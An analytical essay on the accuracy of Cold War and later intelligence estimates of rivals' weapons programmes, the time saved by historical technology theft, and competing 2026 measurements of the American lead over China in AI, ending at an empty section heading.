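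The early analysts were also far too confident. In 1957 and 1958 they treated 14 outcomes as certain, of which six occurred. From 1960 to 1966 analysts treated 31 as certain, and 29 occurred. Miller also calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets, analysts scored 0.52 in 1957 and 1958, worse than always saying 50%. In the 1960s they scored 0.065.

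Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early mistakes. The Corona satellites seem a less likely explanation. They arrived at about the right time, but their nuclear targets were places such as China, India and Israel, whereas the forecasts improved mostly for American allies in Europe and for Japan. Photographs also reveal little about intentions. A reactor can make electricity or plutonium, and photographs could not show what an Indian cabinet would decide. The missile gap was unusually well suited to satellites because it came down to counting large objects.

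*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". The improvement Miller found in a small group of nuclear analysts does not seem to have spread widely.

Bollfrass reached the opposite conclusion to Montgomery and Mount about the direction of error. Writing for Good Authority, he reported that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time. Their errors were usually underestimates, which since the 1960s had been ten times as common as overestimates. The East and West German services he studied were wrong in half of their estimates. For example, the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* records that West German intelligence was still looking for proof of operational Israeli nuclear weapons in 1985, long after Israel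 had built them.

The three counts partly answer different questions. Montgomery and Mount ask how far a programme had got, while Miller asks what a government intended, usually within the next ten years. Bollfrass includes many routine judgments about countries where little was happening. The first question matters most for planning around a lead, because a correct ten-year forecast of a rival's intentions can still be useless to a government that has to decide whether it has two years or five. The evidence on that question is also the weakest, with only sixteen cases and much room for argument over how they were coded.

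Nuclear programmes have also become slower and less likely to succeed. Every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. Analysts who relied on the early record would have overestimated most of the later programmes. No fixed correction, such as always adding two years, would have worked in both periods.

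### Why estimates go wrong

Deception can push an estimate in either direction, depending on whether the rival wants to hide weakness or strength. Khrushchev pretended that a weak Soviet Union was strong. At an air show in July 1955, Soviet bombers flew past Western observers, circled out of sight and flew past again, which made the fleet look much larger than it was. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines, because it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. Argentina also hid its uranium enrichment plant. A former official recalled that when an American nuclear attaché asked to see it, his hosts staged a false visit with everything camouflaged, and the attaché lost his post.

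Mirror-imaging contributed to the Soviet bomb error of 1949, and it also appears in estimates of foreign leaders' decisions. In 1998, India's governing party had promised to make the country a nuclear power. American officials discounted this as a campaign promise and assumed that the new government would weigh the cost of sanctions much as they would. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, blamed mirror-imaging. Critics have also blamed it for the September 1962 estimate in which American analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets would not put strategic weapons in Cuba. *Revisiting Sherman Kent’s Defense of SNIE 85-3-62*, an article for the CIA, finds that the estimate's drafters did not make every error usually attributed to them. Mirror-imaging is easy to diagnose afterward, since almost any wrong guess about a foreign leader can be described that way.

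Worst-case planning deliberately biases estimates upwards. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, explains that an underestimate might bring defeat, whereas people believed an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". In 1950, for example, analysts credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs when they had no stockpile ready for use. Worst-case estimates may suit a general who has to defend a city tomorrow, but a planner who receives one labelled as a best guess, and then adds a safety margin, ends up with two margins. The collection also notes that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to American ones. If belief in a missile gap hastened the American build-up, and that build-up encouraged the Soviet one later in the 1960s, the overestimate helped create some of the threat it had wrongly described.

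The 2002 estimate on Iraq complicates the argument that institutional and political interests skew intelligence. The Bush administration wanted evidence against Saddam Hussein, and the agencies supplied an estimate that was badly wrong. But Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, who recalls that Democrats in Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate. Only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting on the war, and neither the president nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. Pressure may well have coloured the analysis, but the administration evidently didn't wait for the estimate before deciding to invade.

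After the 1991 war, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme far bigger than anyone in Washington had suspected. In 2002, analysts remembered that failure and read missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. *Article Review 119* (Bakich, 2019) discusses Cullen Nutt's theory that agencies generally overcorrect in this way, lowering their standard of proof if they have recently missed a threat and raising it after a false alarm.

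Nutt's evidence comes from Libya and Syria. Israel missed Libya's nuclear programme, which came to light in 2003, and afterwards watched Syria urgently. The Americans had similar information about Syria but had just been humiliated over Iraq. In 2007 Israel gave them photographs of a nuclear reactor inside a Syrian building. The Americans still said only with "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme, despite persistent questioning from Vice President Cheney. Bakich accepts much of this but raises a good objection. American analysts had also missed the threat of the September 2001 attacks, so by Nutt's logic they should then have been quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but they remained sceptical. Past failure therefore probably changes the standard of proof in some offices but not others.

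### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA had a serious argument that it was underrating the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the theory of an explosive arms race, arguing that American officials had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles during the 1960s. After overestimating the Soviet force by hundreds of missiles, they had failed to foresee hundreds that were later built. President Ford's advisory board on intelligence proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret evidence as the CIA and reach their own conclusions. William Colby, the agency's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

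Three outside panels separately examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members accused the CIA of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted them mainly for deterrence. This complaint about mirror-imaging was fair, since Soviet military doctrine did differ from American theory. The panel itself believed the Soviets were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a war.

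Team B's forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. When it found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that they might already have deployed one in secret. This reasoning makes a claim impossible to refute, because a failed search counts in its favour as much as a successful one.

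A later CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated the pace of Soviet missile modernisation. The official estimates were therefore already too high when Team B demanded that they go higher. Team B was correcting for the previous decade's underestimates.

A competing team is still an attractive idea, because a second group may notice assumptions that the first no longer questions. The 1976 Pipes panel was badly designed for this. Its organizers chose people already known for a hard line on the Soviet Union, and they appointed no third group to argue that the CIA was too pessimistic. Nobody arranged to score the two sides' predictions afterwards. The panel's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them to support their case.

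A similar dispute arose over North Korea. In 1995 the agencies stated that no new missile threat to the United States would develop before 2010. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* called this too optimistic and cited the Iraqi programme that the agencies had missed. The Cato Institute's *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* recounts that a commission appointed by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld reported in the summer of 1998 that the threat was greater than the agencies had said. The commission thought North Korea could have an ICBM within about five years of deciding to build one. Weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which seemed to prove the commission right, but it did not successfully test an ICBM until July 2017. By then the official forecast had become too optimistic. According to a newspaper report that Bollfrass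 discusses, officials had told President Trump, who took office that January, that he had at least four years to stop such a missile.

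## How much time does stealing a technology save?

The time theft saves is the gap between when a follower reached some level and when it would have got there without stealing. Nobody can observe the second date, so every figure is an estimate. For the Soviet atomic bomb, the best-studied case, most estimates fall between one and two years. That is much less than the years of American work the spies reported on, because their reports covered only part of the work needed to build a bomb.

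A large project finishes when its slowest part finishes. Suppose a country needs five years to design a weapon and four years to make the material for it, and does both at once. Stealing the complete design at the start saves one year, because the material still takes four years. If the material takes six years, stealing the design saves no time.

### What the atomic spies saved

Soviet researchers first learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far American and German nuclear work had advanced, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of a history by David Holloway. In September 1941 a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. British papers supplied by spies also pointed Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet project in 1943, towards plutonium, which offered a way to avoid the difficult job of separating uranium's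 rare form.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. His most valuable reports were about implosion. Plutonium from a reactor tends to start its chain reaction too early, so a bomb that fired one piece into another would fizzle. The Los Alamos design instead surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that squeezed it evenly from all sides. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of this bomb, including its materials and dimensions.

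Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, had already reported on implosion around the end of 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, added rough sketches of the moulds for the explosives. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other's spying, so the Soviets could compare two independent accounts.

Soviet scientists had to check the stolen material because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected that the Americans might have planted it. He let only a few scientists see it. Others repeated the calculations and experiments without knowing that Kurchatov already had an answer to compare with theirs. This was still quicker than starting from nothing, since Kurchatov could steer them away from methods that had failed in America, but the checking used up some of the time the spies had gained.

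Most of the remaining work was industrial. The Soviets had to find uranium, purify it, build reactors and extract the plutonium. Kurchatov later told a colleague that the 100 tons or so of uranium oxide that Soviet forces found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, which is as much time as all the spying saved by some estimates. The first production reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949. Their full-scale programme took four years from August 1945, compared with about three for the Americans, who had nobody to copy.

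Several informed estimates put the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project at about one to two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs's contribution, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Holloway also estimated one to two years, and thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a slightly wider range for Fuchs alone, six months to two years.

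The agreement among these estimates may be weaker evidence than it looks. Some estimate the time saved by Fuchs alone and others the time saved by all the spies, and the later writers knew the earlier estimates. Several witnesses also had reputations to defend. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet bomb was based on their information, which angered the scientists so much that they published secret records of their own achievements. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but showed that it had left many questions for them to answer.

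The timing of the second Soviet bomb roughly fits an estimate that espionage saved about two years. By 1949 Soviet scientists had a promising design of their own, but they built a copy of the American bomb first because they knew it would work. They tested their own design, which was lighter and considerably more powerful, in September 1951. The comparison is imperfect because the designers had learned from the copy, but without it they could also have started on their own design sooner.

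The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years and would otherwise have lasted five or six, so the spies shortened it by between a fifth and a third. That was a large change for anyone planning around the monopoly, although *Catching Fuchs* calls a saving of this size insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades.

### A bomber copied whole

The Soviets had descriptions of the atomic bomb but complete examples of the B-29, the American bomber that dropped it. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raiding Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept three usable aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. His engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference.

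The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, just under two years after the order. Boeing had taken about two years from its order for prototypes, in late summer 1940, to the first flight in September 1942. Copying was hardly faster by this measure, which leaves out Boeing's earlier studies of large bombers and the engine fires that plagued its early B-29s. Tupolev was copying a version that had already been used in combat, and the Soviets moved quickly into mass production, building about 850.

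To copy the B-29, Soviet engineers had to improve much of their country's aircraft industry. American aluminium sheet came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so they had to decide for each part whether to accept more weight or less strength. For the engine they used a Soviet design descended from an American one that Soviet factories had made under licence in the 1930s. Tupolev had also been working on a similar bomber. A country without his staff or those factories could have had three B-29s for years and learned very little from them.

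The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29, still arrived late. It reached bomber units around 1949, and in the autumn of 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying them in daylight. The Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable to American jets. Its more lasting value was probably what Soviet industry learned from building it.

### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

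Individual weapons programmes are poor evidence about theft in general, because people mostly remember the spectacular ones. East Germany left a much broader record. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical material that informants sent from the West, and the index survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate the spying's effect on productivity.

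The index lists 189,725 items from almost 3,000 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators gave each item a date, a source and keywords such as "Optics" or "IBM". In a 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most frequent keywords to match items to sixteen industrial sectors. They then calculated total factor productivity for each sector in East and West Germany. Total factor productivity is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for.

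They then tested whether the gap between the two countries shrank more over the next three years in sectors that had just received more stolen information relative to their output. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, events that affected every sector in a given year, the size of the initial gap, and patent applications in both countries.

The gap did shrink more in those sectors. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would have been without espionage, and puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 draft estimated that the ratio would have been only about 6% lower, so the size of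 the effect depends a good deal on the method.

Even by the larger estimate, East Germany remained far behind. According to the draft, West German productivity in 1989 was nearly three times East Germany's. If the published percentage is applied to that gap, two decades of spying raised East German productivity from about 30% of the West German level to about 35%. The study does not convert this gain into years. If East German productivity would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, a 15% gain would equal about seven years of growth, but it took twenty years of spying.

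The main estimate would be too high if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked separately at information from informants who were already active in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could have influenced where they worked. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, though the differences could be due to chance. Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether the stolen information was related to productivity in 18 other countries, which did not receive it. Only Luxembourg showed even a weak relationship, and one such result in 18 tests is unsurprising.

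Most of the material was probably useless. The evaluators rated 2.8% of the items they graded "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. Items rated "average" or "valuable" had no measurable effect. The items with the lowest grades seem to have helped somewhat, so either the evaluators misjudged some of them or the analysis can't reliably separate the effects of different grades.

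The benefit was also much larger in sectors where East Germany was already fairly close to the West. The same inflow of information had an estimated effect about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Presumably, engineers could use the stolen details only if they already understood most of the process.

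Electronics was the Stasi's main target, accounting for about 100,000 items. Yet West Germany's advantage in the sector grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The draft estimates that it would have reached 562% without espionage, so spying only slowed East Germany's relative decline in electronics.

Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage displaced East Germany's own research. Patents are an imperfect measure of research effort, because engineers who copy a Western process may work just as hard and have nothing new to patent. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they cite, also found that the state put increasing resources into stealing technology at the expense of its own innovation. She considers the programme a failure, partly because the secrecy that spies need hinders science. Glitz and Meyersson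 call it a success because it raised productivity for very little money. Both could be right if the programme helped factories at first but weakened the country's research over time.

### The Farewell documents

In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. France shared them with Washington, and the US Department of Defense published much of the information in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

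The Soviet Military Industrial Commission turned requests from weapons designers into lists of items for the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors to acquire. It set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year to pay for these items. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors satisfied about a third. They brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and some 100,000 documents annually. The Soviets used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents in military research.

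More than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited from this material, but the benefit was often slight. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reports that the material eliminated or significantly shortened research stages in 27% of them. The most striking Soviet estimate in the article is that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved the aviation and radar industries about five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million.

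Saving five years of development work does not necessarily bring a fighter into service five years sooner. If engineers finish the radar early, the aircraft may still have to wait for its engines. The Department of Defense also says the Soviets saved several hundred person-years by copying the design of a machine for testing memory chips. That is a few years of work for a hundred engineers, but copying the machine would make a new weapon ready sooner only if the weapon's designers had been waiting for the tester.

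The Soviet ministries and the Pentagon both had reasons to exaggerate these numbers. The ministries were rating material they had requested, and the Pentagon was arguing for stronger export controls when it published the results. But a Soviet minister might not have wanted to admit how much he depended on American designs. The estimates are good evidence that theft helped many projects, but weaker evidence of how many years it saved on any of them.

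Once the Americans knew what was on the Soviet shopping lists, they could use them to plant defective technology. Gus Weiss, an official on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, later wrote that the CIA arranged for the Soviets to acquire faulty computer chips, turbines and factory plans. Beria's suspicion had been excessive in the 1940s, but it would have been justified by the 1980s. Checking everything that is stolen reduces the time saved, but using it unchecked may lose time overall.

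### Copying IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so software written for one often wouldn't run on another. The Soviets had already built a respectable large computer, the BESM-6. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) argues that building it had convinced them they could come close to Western computers but not surpass them, so they gave up trying and decided to copy. They announced a new family called Ryad in 1967, and a later CIA study concluded that they made the final decision to follow IBM's pattern in about 1969.

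The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) called the plan to copy IBM's System/360 sound. By using a proven design, the Soviets could avoid expensive development work and run IBM's large library of software. They may also have secretly obtained some System/360 machines and manuals. Their designs were good on paper, and the second-largest Ryad model could supposedly add two numbers in 0.65 microseconds, half the time the comparable IBM machine needed.

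In 1967 the Soviet Union was not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that connected them, and its magnetic disc drives were at an early stage. It planned to start series production of the computers in 1970, but by August 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and only the smaller models had reached limited production or customer tests. Officials had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, whereas the CIA expected a few hundred. One medium-sized model cost about five times as much as its IBM equivalent. CIA analysts thought that stolen machines had probably shortened the work of building a prototype but could not reduce the work of moving from the laboratory to mass production.

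IBM, meanwhile, had announced the successor to the System/360 in 1970. By the mid-1970s the Military Industrial Commission was asking the KGB for documents on three of the newer models, operating system data no older than 1974, and information about IBM's next projects. A country that needs eight years to copy each generation will stay eight years behind unless it copies faster or designs something before the leader does.

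The Department of Defense came close to this conclusion in 1985. It said the Soviets were adequate in nearly all important military technologies but depended on the West for innovation and had to follow the direction Western engineers chose. Soviet rules encouraged this by having officials compare every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it.

It is less clear that copying IBM caused the dependence. The Department of Defense blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West, all of which existed before Ryad. A wholly Soviet family of computers would have needed the same missing circuits and disc drives. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a detailed review in *ACM Computing Surveys*, called the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.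 Many Soviet offices probably got a better computer than they would otherwise have had.

The clearest loss was in Eastern Europe. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had their own computer programmes, several of them based on Western licences. Moscow persuaded all five countries, despite their reluctance, to give Ryad priority, so the bloc lost the chance to find out whether one of those programmes would have produced something better.

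### Is a stolen design enough?

Engineers often have tacit knowledge, which is skill they learned by doing and cannot fully write down. A machinist can tell from experience when a part is about to crack, and a weapons designer learns which calculations to distrust. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued from interviews with American weapons designers that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. They pointed out that most later countries took longer than the United States to build their first bomb, although they should have been much faster if published and stolen information had been enough.

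About twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and they brought home experience that is hard to steal. Britain still needed almost six years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, while the Soviets took four with stolen papers and none of the Los Alamos scientists. Tacit knowledge evidently mattered less here than the resources each government was prepared to spend. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue persuasively that documents alone do not make a bomb, but shortages of money or plutonium may also explain why programmes were slow.

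Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Many scholars had assumed that rising countries could catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* within about three years. China, by contrast, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber-espionage.

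A modern fighter consists of many thousands of parts that affect one another. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli explain that tiny flaws can make the aircraft fail or let enemy radar detect it, so engineers need years of testing to remove them. A set of drawings does not include the results of all those tests or the suppliers who can make each part. In The Washington Post, they give the example of jet engines, where a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. When they wrote, China had not yet produced reliable and powerful turbofans for its most advanced fighters. They also report that the engineers of the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the total cost. A country that stole most of a design could therefore still have to pay almost half the cost of development. But they add that a country in those final stages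 might gain a great deal from one stolen manufacturing detail, which fits the East German evidence.

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal the following year. The two main cases differ in more than complexity. Imperial Germany was already among the world's leading industrial powers when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China began its stealth programme far behind the United States. China may therefore have done worse because it was a less capable copier. Matching the leader's performance is also a demanding standard, because a cheaper aircraft that is nearly as good may be enough if a country can build more of them and fight close to home.

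China's later progress makes the original claim look too pessimistic about the follower. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and later versions use Chinese engines. By 2025, outside estimates put the J-20 fleet above the 187 F-22s delivered to the US Air Force, and China was launching another stealth fighter from an aircraft carrier. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these aircraft would perform, and theft may explain only a small part of the progress. The twelve-year lag supports Gilli and Gilli's view that imitation is slow. But a slow follower can still catch up, especially if the leader stops building the aircraft the follower is trying to match, as the United States did with the F-22 in 2011.

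Soviet experience may also be a poor guide to China's. Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). But The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) points out that Chinese companies belong to global supply chains and that Chinese students and universities take part in international research. People who have worked in a foreign laboratory or supplied a foreign factory bring back some of the tacit knowledge that Soviet spies could rarely obtain.

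### When theft saves the most time

A copy lags the original by the time the copier takes to obtain the technology plus the time it takes to reproduce it. The B-29 had been flying for almost three years when Stalin ordered his engineers to copy it, and the copying took two more. If a rival steals a technology soon after the leader develops it, the lead can therefore shrink to little more than the copying time.

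| Original | Follower | Time lag | What the follower had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, tested 1945 | Soviet bomb, tested 1949 | 4 years | Detailed descriptions |
| B-29, first flown 1942 | Tu-4, first flown 1947 | Almost 5 years | Three complete aircraft |
| Sidewinder missile, in service 1956 | K-13, in service 1960 | About 4 years | A nearly intact missile |
| IBM System/360, first delivered 1965 | Ryad, limited production by 1973 | Up to 8 years | Published designs and probably some machines |

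Copying a technology can be quick in good conditions, as it was with the American Sidewinder missile. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired one of these heat-seeking missiles at a Chinese jet, and it lodged in the aircraft without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which had a copy in service about two years later. The missile was simple, with few moving parts, and Soviet engineers were already designing missiles of their own. They also had the whole missile, so they could measure and test anything that a document would have left out.

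A complete artefact is of little use to a recipient who cannot reproduce it. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from a plant in the Netherlands, along with the names of its suppliers. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years. Khan's network later sold Libya complete centrifuges, thousands of parts and a bomb design. Libya had more than Khan started with, but few engineers who could use it. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, it had not enriched any significant amount of uranium.

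A stolen file of AI model weights would be unusually complete for a stolen technology, because every copy is identical to the original. A recipient with suitable hardware might have that one model working within days.

Knowing that a technology can be built also saves time, because a government can then commit to one method and spend heavily on it. Soviet leaders received reports about the British and American bomb projects from 1941, but kept their own project small throughout the war. Stalin ordered a full-scale effort only in August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The United States could not have used the bomb without revealing that it worked, so the Soviet Union did not need spies to learn this.

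## How is the American lead in AI measured, and why do the figures disagree?

In 2026, published estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from about eight months to almost nothing. Most are defensible. They differ mainly because they compare different models on different tests, and several do not measure time.

In April, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights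 the developer keeps private. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking and puts the open-weight models four to seven months behind.

Other figures are percentages. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found the gap "largely closed", and a summary on the same page puts it at 2.7%. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar figure, 3%, from Bloomberg Intelligence.

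| Source | Date | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American model | Users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months on average |
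| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the best Anthropic model | LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks | 3% |

### How CAISI calculates a lag

CAISI adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered exam questions of varying difficulty. The AI models take the place of the students, and each benchmark task is a question. CAISI gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

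p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model of ability θ has probability p of solving a task of difficulty δ, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Its chance is even when its ability equals the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out.

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and equal weight to each benchmark within a field.

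It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success on a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the day before V4 Pro, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should have about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task.

The twelvefold gap is in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 doesn't solve twelve times as many tasks as V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, a gap of only nine points. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mistakenly describes a 400-point rise on CAISI's scale as a tenfold jump in the probability, rather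 than the odds, of solving a task. The probability can't rise tenfold if the model already solves the task more than 10% of the time.

To convert the scores into a lead in months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and fits a straight line through each group. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

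### Two months or eight?

DeepSeek's published results show V4 Pro performing about as well, on tests DeepSeek chose, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI used different tests and estimated a lag of about eight months. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and two American models show where the extra six months come from.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | V4 Pro (April 2026) |
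|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
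| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and almost equalled it on the fifth. On these tests alone, it was at most two or three months behind, much as DeepSeek's own results implied. Most of the longer lag comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and at least 33 behind GPT-5.5. The two sides therefore agree reasonably well about what V4 Pro can do but disagree about which tests should count.

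PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are not public. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen, although a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 set. CTF-Archive-Diamond is less secret, because CAISI built it from 285 hacking challenges on a university's training platform.

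In software engineering, V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and calls this the industry standard. American companies do it too, so this would explain the difference only if it raised Chinese models' scores more. V4 Pro might also be worse at the long, unfamiliar jobs in PortBench, perhaps because skills copied from another model transfer unevenly. Nine benchmarks are too few to separate these explanations.

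The size of the lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. GPT-5.5's advantage averages 14 percentage points across the nine tests but 20 across the five fields, because cyber and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the second average and each rest on one test where V4 Pro did badly. CAISI estimates abilities by fitting a statistical model rather than averaging percentages, but it also weights the five fields equally. That is reasonable, though someone who wanted a model for scientific work would weight them differently and get a shorter lag.

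### Can an American agency measure an American lead?

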